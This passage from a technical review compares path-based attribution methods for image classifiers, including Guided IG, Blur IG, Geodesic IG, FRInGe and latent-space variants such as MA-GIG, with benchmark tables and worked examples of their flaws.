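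### Paths from diffusion models

*Denoising Diffusion Path* (DDPath), also from 2024, uses a diffusion model to build a path of straight segments. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from an image a little at a time. The images along the path are samples from Gaussian distributions centred on the photograph being explained, and the noise gradually decreases.

Such a path preserves completeness wherever its corners are. On each segment, the attributions add up to the change in output between its two ends. Summing the segments cancels the outputs at the intermediate corners and leaves the output at the end of the path minus the output at the start. However, the points between corners are still blends of two images, so the corners need to be close together.

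It's less clear that this path suits the classifier. A diffusion model is trained on noisy images, so a heavily noisy photograph is an ordinary input for it. Unless the classifier was also trained on heavy noise, the same image may be far from its training data. The paper reports clearer maps and better scores than traditional path methods.

### Choosing which part of the code to change first

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, take both the data and the classifier into account. Guided IG moves the pixels with the smallest gradients first, to avoid steep regions of the classifier's output. Their method, MA-GIG, does the same with the numbers in a VAE's code:

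1. Encode the baseline and the input, and start from the baseline's code.
2. Decode the current code and compute the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to each number in it, J(z)ᵀ∇F.
3. Select the 5% of numbers with the smallest gradients, and move them part or all of the way to their values in the input's code.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the chosen number of steps is used up (200 in the experiments).
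5. Replace the first and last decoded images with the real baseline and the real input.
6. For each pixel, multiply the gradient at each image by the change to the next image, and add up the products.

Kim and colleagues argue for working in latent space because changing a few pixels alone almost always breaks the relations between pixels. On the circle, moving x₁ by 0.1 from (0.71, 0.71) gives (0.81, 0.71), which is 1.07 from the centre instead of 1. Changing one number in the latent code alters many pixels together, in a combination the decoder has learned. They prove that Guided IG's steps leave the data manifold under certain conditions, one being that the step starts on the manifold. A path from a baseline of zeros doesn't meet that condition at its start, because an all-zero image isn't a real photograph. The corresponding guarantee for MA-GIG assumes an autoencoder that reconstructs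 every real image exactly and produces only real images. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real VAEs fall short of this.

The intermediate codes can also be unusual. Stable Diffusion's VAE encodes a 256 × 256 pixel photograph as a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers in each cell, and each cell mainly describes one small patch of the image. Partway along the path, some of these numbers come from the photograph and others from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues warned about this kind of mixture for the Shapley value, and it also occurs here in latent space. The decoder probably smooths some of the joins, but Kim and colleagues concede that some intermediate images look like artifacts.

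The published pseudocode doesn't exclude numbers that have already reached their targets, so the same ones can keep being selected for the 5%. The rest then stay at their baseline values until the final step, which moves them the remaining distance in a single jump. Kim and colleagues observe that MA-GIG's large gradients occur mostly near the input. They regard this as a strength because the object is fully formed there, but a large final jump could also contribute to the pattern.

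### The 2026 re-test

Kim and colleagues compared MA-GIG with seven other methods, including Enhanced IG and Manifold IG but not DDPath. They used the same pets and flowers and added ImageNet. The classifiers had learned from real photographs, so this was also a test of latent paths under more ordinary conditions than in 2024. These are the DiffID scores for ResNet-18, where higher is better:

| Method | Pets (370 images) | Flowers (500) | ImageNet (500) | ImageNet (5,000) |
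|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.379 | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.154 |
| Enhanced IG | 0.360 | 0.170 | 0.133 | 0.149 |
| Manifold IG | 0.349 | 0.167 | 0.152 | 0.163 |
| IG² | 0.382 | 0.019 | 0.182 | 0.200 |
| Guided IG | 0.363 | 0.189 | 0.254 | 0.253 |
| MA-GIG | 0.464 | 0.239 | 0.271 | 0.267 |

In the main comparison, Enhanced IG scored below plain IG on all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, and Manifold IG scored below it on eight. Most of the differences were small, but the comparison provides no evidence that moving the path into latent space is enough to improve the score.

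The result is much weaker evidence against geodesics. Kim and colleagues ran only 2 rounds of geodesic optimisation, while the original paper ran up to 300. Since the original algorithm starts from a straight latent line, their version of Manifold IG probably stayed close to Enhanced IG. The strong results from 2024 came from different measures and from classifiers trained on reconstructions, so the two papers don't directly contradict each other. We don't yet know whether a fully optimised geodesic helps with an ordinary classifier.

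MA-GIG had the highest DiffID score in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was VGG-16 on the pets, where IG² scored 0.608 and MA-GIG scored 0.591. The share of MA-GIG's lead that comes from the generative model varies a lot. On the 5,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided IG, which doesn't use a generative model, achieved almost 90% of MA-GIG's lead over IG, and its deletion score was slightly better (0.068 against 0.076, where lower is better). With the same classifier on the pets, Guided IG did slightly worse than IG, while MA-GIG did much better than both.

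IG, Guided IG and the latent-space methods all started from a baseline of zeros. As the second section described, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* found that IG improved greatly with a blurred baseline, and that the advantage of a different path almost disappeared. A blurred baseline could also remove some of MA-GIG's lead. Kim and colleagues report that Grad-CAM, which is not a path method and locates important regions from a network's last convolutional layer, still does better on insertion for ImageNet.

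### How realistic are the intermediate images?

Kim and colleagues also compared each intermediate image on the path with the photograph being explained. They used LPIPS, a distance between images that approximates human judgements of similarity. On ImageNet, the average distance along the path was 0.665 for Guided IG and 0.475 for MA-GIG. MA-GIG reduced the distance by between 27% and 29% on all three datasets.

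These figures measure closeness to one photograph more than realism. A real photograph of something else would have a large LPIPS distance, and a path that moved quickly to its endpoint and stayed there would have a small average distance even if its early images looked odd. Kim and colleagues call LPIPS a proxy for this reason. They also compared the intermediate images with real ones using the internal features of ResNet-18 and of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. One test counts how many path points fall within the region occupied by real images, estimated from the distances between neighbouring real images. They report that MA-GIG stayed closer to real images than Guided IG did. This evidence is more relevant to realism, but it concerns only relative closeness, and a network's features may not capture everything that makes an image unrealistic.

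The midpoint problem from the previous section also occurs in latent space. The Stable Diffusion code described above contains 4,096 numbers. If they were independent standard Gaussians, the midpoint of a straight line between two codes would be about 26 standard deviations too short. Spherical interpolation avoids this by following an arc between the codes. Kim and colleagues tried it with four VAEs and three classifiers on each dataset. It raised MA-GIG's DiffID score in 9 of 12 cases on the pets, 7 of 12 on ImageNet and none of 12 on the flowers. Correcting the length therefore doesn't guarantee a better score, and Kim and colleagues keep the straight line as their default.

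### The costs of a second model

A decoded path ends at the photograph's reconstruction, which the classifier may score differently. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph 0.95 and its reconstruction 0.80, and gives 0.01 to both the baseline and its reconstruction. The attributions along the decoded path then add up to 0.79, although the user wanted to explain the 0.94 difference between the photograph's and baseline's scores. Adding steps does not close this gap. MA-GIG's corrected endpoints account for the missing 0.15, but they assign it in the last step, from the final decoded image to the photograph, using a single gradient. If the VAE loses fine texture that the classifier relies on, this one gradient determines much of the explanation.

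A more accurate VAE doesn't necessarily give better attributions. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, Kim and colleagues compared the VAEs of four image generators:

| VAE taken from | Reconstruction error | DiffID |
|---|---|---|
| MAR, trained on ImageNet | 0.00337 | 0.263 |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 0.00353 | 0.254 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.00275 | 0.264 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 0.00247 | 0.233 |

Kandinsky's VAE had the smallest reconstruction error but also the lowest score, below the 0.254 that Guided IG achieved without a VAE. For VGG-16 on the flowers, however, it was the best of the four. Across all settings, the correlation between reconstruction error and DiffID averaged 0.41, so if anything the less accurate VAEs did better. Kim and colleagues suggest that it matters more whether the VAE suits the kind of image being explained. Users therefore have no simple way to choose a VAE in advance.

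Poorly covered classes are a particular risk. A VAE trained on few examples of a rare dog breed may decode that breed's code as a more common breed. The score for the rare breed would then stay low along the decoded path and jump on the final leg. Running the classifier on the reconstruction would reveal this problem before anyone relied on the map. Kim and colleagues call for better diagnostics of this kind.

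The map may also reflect what the VAE has learned about images more than what the classifier uses. Kim and colleagues tested this by randomising the classifier's weights and measuring how consistently the attributions changed. MA-GIG scored 0.625, Guided IG 0.308 and IG 0.073, which is good evidence that MA-GIG's maps depend on the classifier. Enhanced IG and Manifold IG scored close to zero (0.013 and −0.003). In the flower photographs, MA-GIG also highlighted watermarks that often appear with certain species, such as sunflowers. Its VAE therefore didn't hide this unintended cue, though a VAE that failed to reproduce watermarks might have.

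The amount of computation depends heavily on the method. For a path of 200 steps, 300 rounds of geodesic optimisation require about 60,000 gradients through the decoder per photograph, and the search for a suitable step size adds more computation. MA-GIG needs roughly one forward and one backward pass through the decoder per step, on top of IG's passes through the classifier, and it can use an existing VAE. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* gives the added complexity and computation of separately trained generators as a reason to construct the path from the image itself.

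## Can a better path be found without a model of the data?

Several methods change the path without a generative model, using only the image or the classifier being explained. Blur IG and Spectral IG base their paths on the structure of the image, such as the difference between outlines and fine texture. Guided IG, IG², Geodesic IG and FRInGe choose their paths using the classifier's gradients or predictions. Most of these methods are designed to reduce noise in the attribution map, and realistic intermediate points are at best a side effect.

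### From blurred to sharp

Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) introduced it in *Attribution in Scale and Space*. Write x(a, b) for the brightness of the pixel in column a and row b. The image at blur level s is then

x_s(a, b) = Σₘ Σₙ (1/πs) · e^(−(m² + n²)/s) · x(a − m, b − n)

so each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbourhood. (The published formula has the pixel's own coordinates in the exponent, which looks like a slip.) The attribution of pixel i is

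Aᵢ = ∫ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(x_s) · (dx_s,ᵢ/ds) ds, with s running from ∞ down to 0

In practice, users of a blur path have to choose a finite blur level to start from, though Xu and colleagues say the method removes the need to choose a baseline.

IG with a blurred baseline has the same endpoints as Blur IG, but it blends the blurred image with the sharp one, so all details return at the same rate. In Blur IG, a pattern of stripes that repeats every p pixels keeps a fraction e^(−π²s/p²) of its contrast. At s = 100, stripes 100 pixels apart keep 91% of their contrast, while stripes 10 pixels apart keep less than 0.01%. Coarse shapes therefore appear well before fine texture.

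This also shows the scale at which a network recognises something. With the classifier Inception-ResNet-v2, most of the score for a steel arch bridge appeared while the blur's width σ fell from 6 to 3 pixels. For a Maltese dog, most of the score appeared below 3 pixels, probably because dog breeds differ in fine details.

Xu and colleagues wanted a path that only removes information from the photograph as the blur increases. If a step adds a feature, the score may change because the network has detected something that was never in the photograph. A baseline of random noise adds bright and dark spots, which they blame for false attributions around a starfish. Gaussian blur never makes an existing bright spot brighter or a dark spot darker, but it can create a new bright spot, for example by erasing a thin ridge that joined a dim patch to a brighter one. Their method, Blur IG, aims for cleaner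 intermediate images as well as less noise, but it doesn't check whether a heavily blurred photograph resembles the training data.

One of their examples tests a map against the model's behaviour. The network correctly classified a container as "eggnog". Blur IG highlighted the packaging label, while IG from a random baseline and Grad-CAM highlighted the top of the container. The network classified similar containers without the label as "water jug", which suggests that Blur IG was right to highlight the label, at least for this image.

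### Strong patterns before weak ones

Spectral IG orders the image's content by strength. It treats the difference between the photograph and the baseline as a matrix, one colour channel at a time, and splits it into simple patterns with a singular value decomposition:

x − x′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each pattern is a vertical profile uⱼ multiplied by a horizontal profile vⱼ, and the singular value σⱼ is its strength. The path is

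γ(t) = x′ + Σⱼ φⱼ(t) · σⱼuⱼvⱼᵀ

where φⱼ rises steadily from 0 to 1 between t = rⱼ and t = rⱼ + ω, with rⱼ = (1 − ω)(1 − σⱼ/σ₁). At the default of ω = 0.4, the strongest pattern enters between t = 0 and t = 0.4, one half as strong enters between 0.3 and 0.7, and the weakest enter between about 0.6 and 1. Setting ω = 1 gives the straight line of IG.

Classifiers often react erratically to fine texture, so the path adds it late to reduce noise. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* justifies this order with a theorem that the first k patterns give the smallest squared error of any approximation using k patterns. According to the paper, Blur IG, Guided IG and SAMP, which searches for its path by random sampling, have no comparable guarantee. The paper also says that the theorem doesn't make the attributions faithful to the model.

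A pattern's strength isn't the same as its coarseness either, as the paper acknowledges. A vertical line is a single pattern, but a diagonal line 100 pixels long consists of 100 equally weak ones, so tilting a line changes when it appears along the path. The early images are also unrealistic. They contain only a few row-and-column patterns, so they look more like plaid than like a photograph.

Spectral IG needs one decomposition per image, which adds almost no computation to IG. Its lead over IG nearly vanished when both started from a blurred image, as the second section described. This may be because a blurred baseline already contains the coarse content, so only the fine detail is left to put in order.

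### Guided IG moves the least sensitive pixels first

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, trace much of IG's noise to steep regions along the straight line. In one of their examples, the output hardly changed over the last 70% of the path, yet the gradient stayed large. Since every pixel moves at once on a straight line, each one collects credit or blame. These contributions cancel in the total but remain visible in the map. The paper measures the problem as

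noise = Σᵢ ∫₀¹ |(∂F/∂xᵢ)(γ(t)) · (dγᵢ/dt)| dt

This sum can't be smaller than the change in output, and it exceeds that change whenever contributions cancel. Finding the path that minimises it would require knowing the gradient everywhere, so Guided IG makes the best choice it can at each step:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their values in the photograph, select the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients.
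3. Move the selected pixels towards those values and leave all others unchanged.
4. Give each pixel that moved an attribution equal to its change times its gradient.
5. Repeat with the new image until it matches the photograph, and add up each pixel's attributions.

A function with two features shows how this can change the attributions. Let F = min(1, 2x₁ + x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). IG gives (2/3, 1/3). The gradients at the baseline are 2 and 1, so Guided IG moves x₂ first, which raises the output to its maximum of 1. Moving x₁ then has no effect, so the attributions are (0, 1), even though the function was twice as sensitive to x₁ at the baseline.

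Guided IG is designed mainly to reduce noise. Halfway along its path, some pixels already have their final colours while others are still black, unlike in a photograph. Kapishnikov and colleagues worry that the path could stray too far from the data, and offer a version in which it must pass through anchors, which are points on the straight line. Two evenly spaced anchors restore the answer (2/3, 1/3) in the example. However, anchors also bring back some of the steep regions that the method is meant to avoid, and the images on the straight line aren't realistic either.

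### IG² heads for another class

IG², from 2024, uses gradients to build both a contrasting baseline and the path to it. It repeatedly changes the input photograph so that the network's internal representation moves closer to that of a reference image from another class. The last image is the baseline, and the images in between form the path.

The path is meant to avoid saturation and follow the changes that matter for the decision, but it is not designed to pass through realistic points. Small changes along a network's gradients can alter its prediction while barely changing how the picture looks to a person, so the baseline may be a picture that the network misclassifies rather than a plausible member of the other class.

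### Geodesic IG looks for the path of least resistance

Guided IG considers one step at a time, whereas Geodesic IG tries to find a good path as a whole. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* defines the length of a path through the classifier's own gradient:

length = ∫₀¹ |∇F(γ(t)) · γ′(t)| dt

It then integrates gradients along the shortest path, the geodesic. Manifold IG also follows geodesics, but measures length with a decoder.

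The paper concludes that geodesics avoid steep regions as far as possible, but this doesn't follow from the definition. The length is the total rise and fall of the output along the path. Any path on which the output only rises has length F(x) − F(x′), however steep the regions it crosses, and no path can be shorter. There are usually many such paths. Geodesic IG avoids steep regions because of the way it approximates the shortest path.

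For data with few features, it uses a nearest-neighbour solver that works like a route planner:

1. Collect points between the baseline and the input, either from the data or by generating them.
2. Link each point to its nearest neighbours (15 in the experiments).
3. Give each link a cost, its length times the average size of the gradient along it.
4. Find the cheapest chain of links from baseline to input with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest routes.
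5. Integrate the gradients along this chain.

Step 3 penalizes each link for the full size of the gradient, even where the link runs sideways across a slope and the output doesn't change, so this solver avoids steep regions. If the points are real data, the path also tends to stay near real data, so the solver can reduce noise and give more realistic points along the path.

Images have too many dimensions for a few thousand points to cover, so the paper uses a variational solver for them. The solver starts with the straight line and shifts its points to reduce two penalties. One penalty grows with the distance from the straight line and the other with the size of the gradient, weighted by a constant β. The published formula subtracts the gradient penalty, which would pull the path towards steep regions, but the text describes the opposite. The solver learns an average shift and a spread for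 each point, and an extra penalty keeps the two ends of the path in place. Nothing in the solver favours realistic images, and the paper describes the resulting paths as heuristic approximations.

The paper's theoretical argument rests on a new axiom, no-cancellation completeness, which requires the absolute values of the attributions to add up to the absolute change in output. The paper claims that a path satisfies this axiom exactly when it is a geodesic, but the function F = x₁ − x₂ is a counterexample. Every path from (0, 0) to (2, 1) gives attributions of (2, −1), whose absolute values add up to 3, while the output changes by only 1. The straight line is therefore a shortest path that violates the axiom. It is also unclear why the axiom is desirable. If a bank's model counts income in an applicant's favour and debt against them, the attributions for income and debt should have opposite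 signs.

The published formula for the nearest-neighbour version also multiplies the gradients by each feature's overall change instead of its change on each link. Latent IG does the same, and completeness generally fails for both methods.

### FRInGe plans its path through predictions

On its way to the uniform prediction, FRInGe chooses a series of predictions first and then looks for images that produce them. Write p for the model's prediction for the photograph and q for the uniform one. Martino and Tschiatschek take the square root of every class probability. The probabilities add up to 1, so the squares of these roots do too, and each prediction becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1. With θ for the angle between √p and √q, the path follows the arc

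s(t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) · √p + sin(tθ) · √q] / sin θ

and squaring each entry of s(t) gives the prediction to aim for at that point. The arc is the shortest path under the Fisher-Rao distance, a standard statistical measure of how different two probability distributions are. With two classes, the prediction halfway from (1, 0) to (1/2, 1/2) is about (0.85, 0.15), whereas a straight line would give (0.75, 0.25).

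At each step, FRInGe changes the image to bring the classifier's prediction closer to the next target, taking into account how strongly each change would affect the prediction. It limits the size of the step and penalises speckled changes. The attributions come from the classifier's gradients along the resulting series of images. FRInGe is meant to remove the need to choose a baseline image and to reduce noise. The penalty on speckle may make the images look more natural, but the paper doesn't measure this.

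Much of FRInGe's performance seems to come from that penalty. Without it, FRInGe scored below IG on the insertion test for all six networks, and slightly below a version that ignored the Fisher-Rao geometry when choosing its steps. The paper shows only single images for smoothing without the geometry, so it isn't clear how much the geometry contributes.

### Scores and running times

Martino and Tschiatschek ran the broadest comparison of these paths, using 1,001 ImageNet photographs and six networks. The table gives their results for ResNet-50. The last column shows scores on a variant of the insertion test that also checks magnitudes, so a pixel with 5% of the attribution should restore about 5% of the model's confidence.

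| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion with magnitudes (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.481 | 0.226 | 0.516 |
| IG² | 0.424 | 0.233 | 0.492 |
| Guided IG | 0.527 | 0.183 | 0.551 |
| Geodesic IG | 0.527 | 0.159 | 0.523 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.582 | 0.144 | 0.562 |
| Blur IG | 0.621 | 0.128 | 0.619 |
| FRInGe | 0.581 | 0.161 | 0.648 |
| FRInGe, other classes grouped | 0.618 | 0.122 | 0.635 |

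Guided IG and Geodesic IG beat IG on insertion and deletion for all six networks. But SmoothGrad, which follows no path, beat both methods on both tests for every network. The gains over IG are therefore weak evidence that a carefully chosen path is necessary. IG² scored below IG on insertion for all six networks, although it did better than IG on pets and ImageNet in the previous section's re-test.

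Blur IG had the best insertion and deletion scores among the ten existing methods for every network. These tests replace pixels with blurred ones, and Martino and Tschiatschek acknowledge that this may favour a path made of blurred images. The comparison also has no results for IG from a blurred baseline, so we can't tell how much of Blur IG's lead comes from its path.

FRInGe beat all ten existing methods on the insertion test with magnitudes for five of the six networks. Its settings were tuned on some of the same photographs, partly to improve insertion and deletion scores, so these results probably overstate how well it would do on new images.

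On infidelity, the test with random changes to the photograph, Geodesic IG's error was in the thousands, while most methods scored below 0.5. Infidelity depends on the values of the attributions, whereas insertion and deletion depend only on how the attributions rank the pixels. So Geodesic IG probably ranked pixels fairly well but gave them attributions that were far too large, which fits the problem with its published formula.

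The 2025 paper on Geodesic IG tested the variational solver on 100 photographs from Pascal VOC, with a ConvNeXt classifier and a black baseline. Masking the pixels that Geodesic IG ranked highest lowered the predicted probability more than masking the top pixels from the other methods. Geodesic IG scored 0.27, compared with 0.21 for IG and 0.16 for a random ranking. Multiplying each pixel by its gradient at the photograph, which uses no path, also scored 0.21. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

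Geodesic IG took about 840 seconds per photograph in this test, compared with 1 second for IG and 5 for Guided IG. Guided IG needs about as many gradients as IG, but has to compute them one after another because each step depends on the previous one. Blur IG requires the same computation as IG, plus the blurring.

FRInGe took between 44 and 319 seconds on a fast graphics processor, or 5 to 22 times as long as IG with 300 steps. In a smaller test with looser settings, the version that groups the other classes took 0.6 seconds and the full version took 6.5 seconds. However, the faster version's attributions differed from the actual change in output by 48% on average, compared with 5.5% for the full version. With its tuned settings, full FRInGe still had a 42% difference on ResNet-50, but only 1% on ResNet-18.

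### Can the path avoid what it should explain?

A path that avoids large gradients may also avoid regions where the model responds to important features. Completeness limits this problem because the output still has to change from its baseline value to its final value somewhere along the path, but the choice of path determines which features are changing when it does.

The result can also be sensitive to small changes in the model. With F = min(1, 1.01x₁ + x₂) and the same endpoints as before, Guided IG gives all the credit to x₂. If the coefficient of x₁ drops from 1.01 to 0.99, x₁ gets 99% of the credit. IG splits the credit almost evenly in both cases.

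Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that many large gradients on the straight path have little to do with the prediction. Images very close to a point on the path can have much higher or lower scores, which makes the gradient there large even where the output along the path is flat. A path that avoids such places should remove noise without removing the explanation.

They support this with a test on closed loops. Each loop runs from a photograph through random points and back again, so the output ends where it began. They argue that every pixel's attribution should be zero, because a loop and its reverse cancel. Over 10,000 loops, Guided IG's squared error was 19% to 28% of IG's, depending on the network. But a method that keeps attributions small will do well on this test even if the gradients it avoids are the wrong ones to avoid.

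Their results on medical images suggest that the objection is sometimes right. They compared attribution maps with regions marked by people, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An edge detector that ignores the network served as a control:

| Method | ImageNet, Inception v2 | Open Images, ResNet | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
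| Blur IG | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

Without anchors, Guided IG had the best scores on ordinary photographs but did worse than the edge detector on retinal ones. With random baselines, its retinal score fell to 0.510, close to chance. Signs of eye disease can be tiny, and a network trained to find them may have large gradients there, so Guided IG would reveal them last. Kapishnikov and colleagues note that the method seems to depend on anchors for these images but don't test why. The sample was small (165 photographs), and the marked regions show where people see disease, which may not be what the network used.

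Guided IG also did poorly on an artificial dataset in the Geodesic IG paper, where a small network separated two interlocking crescents of points. The network's output was nearly flat except at the steep boundary between the crescents. Methods were scored on whether the points with the largest attributions belonged to the correct crescent, with 0.60 as the best possible score and 0.30 as chance. Guided IG scored 0.361, below IG's 0.487. Geodesic IG, which also avoids steep regions, scored 0.531 with the nearest-neighbour solver, so avoiding them did not hurt every method.

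*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* gives a different reason for using the model to steer the path. It argues that an explanation should describe the model as it is, including its biases. A path restricted to realistic data may hide a bias, according to the paper, while one shaped by the model's gradients can make it more visible. This is plausible, but none of the paper's experiments test it.

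FRInGe is less open to the objection because it spaces its steps by how much the prediction changes, so it tends to sample more where the model reacts. The opposite risk is that a path follows the model's reactions too closely, and the attribution may then reflect how to fool the network. In one example, Martino and Tschiatschek followed the target predictions without the Fisher-Rao geometry or the smoothing. The prediction changed substantially while the picture looked almost the same, and the resulting map was speckled.

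## Can the straight path be kept and its unreliable parts discounted?

Keeping IG's straight line and reweighting its parts takes less computation than building a new path. Which parts should get less weight depends on where along the line the output changes and where the gradients accumulate.

### Where the attribution comes from

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured both for three image classifiers on 2,500 ImageNet photographs, with a baseline of zeros. For each photograph, they found the point on the line where the class score had completed 90% of its rise, then computed attributions separately for the stretches before and after it. These two parts, Left IG and Right IG, add up to IG.

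| Network | Average position of the 90% mark (0 = baseline, 1 = photograph) | Size of Right IG relative to Left IG | Similarity of IG to Left IG | Similarity of IG to Right IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.7 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

By completeness, Left IG accounts for 90% of the change in output and Right IG for 10%. Yet Right IG has the larger attributions, and the full IG map resembles Right IG more than Left IG. Contributions on the plateau nearly cancel when summed across pixels, but they still appear in the map. Guided IG was designed to avoid this problem. The largest individual gradients occur early in the path, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* also found for Inception V4, but the plateau is longer, so its smaller gradients add up to more.

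Left IG also did better in tests. Miglani and colleagues compared the effects of removing the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels, where a larger gap is better. For Inception-v3 the gap was 0.284 with Left IG, 0.249 with IG and 0.157 with Right IG. Small random changes to the photograph altered Left IG less than Right IG. The order was the same for all three networks. The removal test sets pixels to zero, the baseline value, which may favour gradients from near the baseline. Even so, these results are a problem for anyone who wants to rely on realistic points, because the gradients were noisier at the end of the path nearer the photograph.

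These measurements use the logit, the raw class score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Explaining the probability p instead multiplies the logit's gradient by p(1 − p), ignoring the terms for other classes. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but 0.02 at p = 0.98, so it gives the plateau little weight when the network is confident. If p levels off at 0.6, the factor is 0.24, close to its maximum, and barely reduces the plateau's weight.

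### More weight near the input

Kamalov, Al Falasi and Thabtah (2025), in *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification*, add a weight g(u) for each position u on the line:

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ g(u) · (∂F/∂xᵢ)(x′ + u(x − x′)) du

The weight g(u) is 1 everywhere in IG and drops from 1 to 0 at the 90% mark in Left IG. The attributions add up to the weighted change in output, so completeness generally fails unless the weight is 1 wherever the output changes. The method has been applied to brain scans of people at different stages of dementia, where the maps reportedly highlight clinically meaningful regions.

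The formula does not specify g. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, derive a choice of g from the problem of unrealistic baselines. They draw many baselines from positions on the line, run IG from each to the input, and average the results. This is expected gradients with the line as the reference distribution.

A baseline at position s uses only the gradients between s and the input. The gradient at position u therefore counts once for every baseline that starts before u, and its weight is the share of baselines that do. This share is G(u), the cumulative distribution of the sampled positions:

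PSIGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ G(u) · (∂F/∂xᵢ)(x′ + u(x − x′)) du

One weighted sum along the line gives the same average without drawing any baselines, with the same amount of computation as ordinary IG. With uniform sampling, G(u) = u, so a gradient halfway along the line gets half the weight of one at the input.

Take the first section's example again, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from 0 to 2, whose gradient drops from 1 to 0 halfway. Uniform sampling gives

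2 · ∫₀^(1/2) u du = 2 · 1/8 = 0.25

whereas IG gives 1. The missing 0.75 is the mean output along the path. The output averages 0.5 on the first half of the line and equals 1 on the second, so its overall mean is 0.75. In general, the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the mean output over the sampled positions. They explain why the output at the photograph is higher than at a typical point on the path, and on a long plateau it is hardly higher at all.

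Kamalov and colleagues also prove that uniform sampling cuts the variance of the attributions to a third if the gradient noise is independent from one point to the next. They confirmed this on three simple functions with such noise added, but did not test the method on images. The weights also shrink the signal, which makes this result less useful. If the true gradient is constant, the attribution halves while the standard deviation of the noise falls to 58% of its former value, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the signal. The paper describes the method as filtering out noise that accumulates early on the path, but Miglani and colleagues found the late part noisier.

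### More weight where the output changes

Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, weight the line by how fast the output is rising:

IDGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(x′ + u(x − x′)) · (dF/du) du

Points on a flat stretch get no weight. The sharp rise may occupy only a small part of the line, so the method first runs the model at evenly spaced points and then puts most of its gradient samples where the output rises. In one example, 31 of 50 samples fell in the first fifth of the line, where the logit rose from 0 to 7.2.

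The paper claims completeness for models whose output never falls, but the ReLU example contradicts this. In that example, dF/du is 2 on the first half of the line, so the attribution is 2 · ∫₀^(1/2) 1 · 2 du = 2, while the output rises by only 1. The attributions add up to the integral of (dF/du)², so doubling the model's output quadruples them. When the output falls, attributions can also have the wrong sign. For F = −x between 0 and 1, the gradient and the weight are both negative, so x gets an attribution of +1 for lowering the output by 1.

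Insertion and deletion tests use only the order of the attributions, so the wrong total doesn't affect them. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, Integrated Decision Gradients had the best score in all twelve comparisons. For ResNet-101 the results were:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.498 | 0.181 |
| Left IG | 0.535 | 0.148 |
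| Guided IG | 0.547 | 0.155 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 0.592 | 0.108 |

The new sampling contributes part of the gain. In a separate test on the same network, replacing evenly spaced samples with the new ones raised the insertion score from 0.513 to 0.532 for IG and from 0.546 to 0.586 for Integrated Decision Gradients.

### Two corrections that pull in opposite directions

For one photograph, Walker and colleagues remark that the gradients at position 0.02 on the path alone explain the decision very well. With a black baseline, the image at that point has 2% of the photograph's brightness, so its brightest pixel is at most 5 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Weighting by the change in output can therefore base the explanation mostly on nearly black images. Weighting towards the input favours more realistic images but can discard the part of the path where the decision forms.

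A small example shows how much this matters. Let

F = 0.9 · min(1, 5x₁) + 0.1 · x₂

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Feature x₁ produces 90% of the output in the first fifth of the line, and x₂ slowly adds the rest.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Share of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Left IG | 0.88 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 4.14 | 0.10 | 98% |
| Path-Sampled IG, uniform | 0.09 | 0.05 | 64% |

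The features don't interact here, so every path gives x₁ exactly 90% of the credit. All three weightings change that share because they favour features according to where on the straight line those features affect the output, which depends on the baseline as well as the model.

A milder discount can avoid the conflict if the output is flat at the start of the line. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, the average output over 100 ImageNet photographs was flat there, then rose quickly and levelled off. If Path-Sampled IG placed all its baselines within the flat stretch, it would drop the most unrealistic points and barely change the total. Finding that stretch requires plotting the output along the line, which Miglani and colleagues recommend anyway. But the output may still rise at points far from real data, and no weighting can make those points realistic.

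### Starting from similar images

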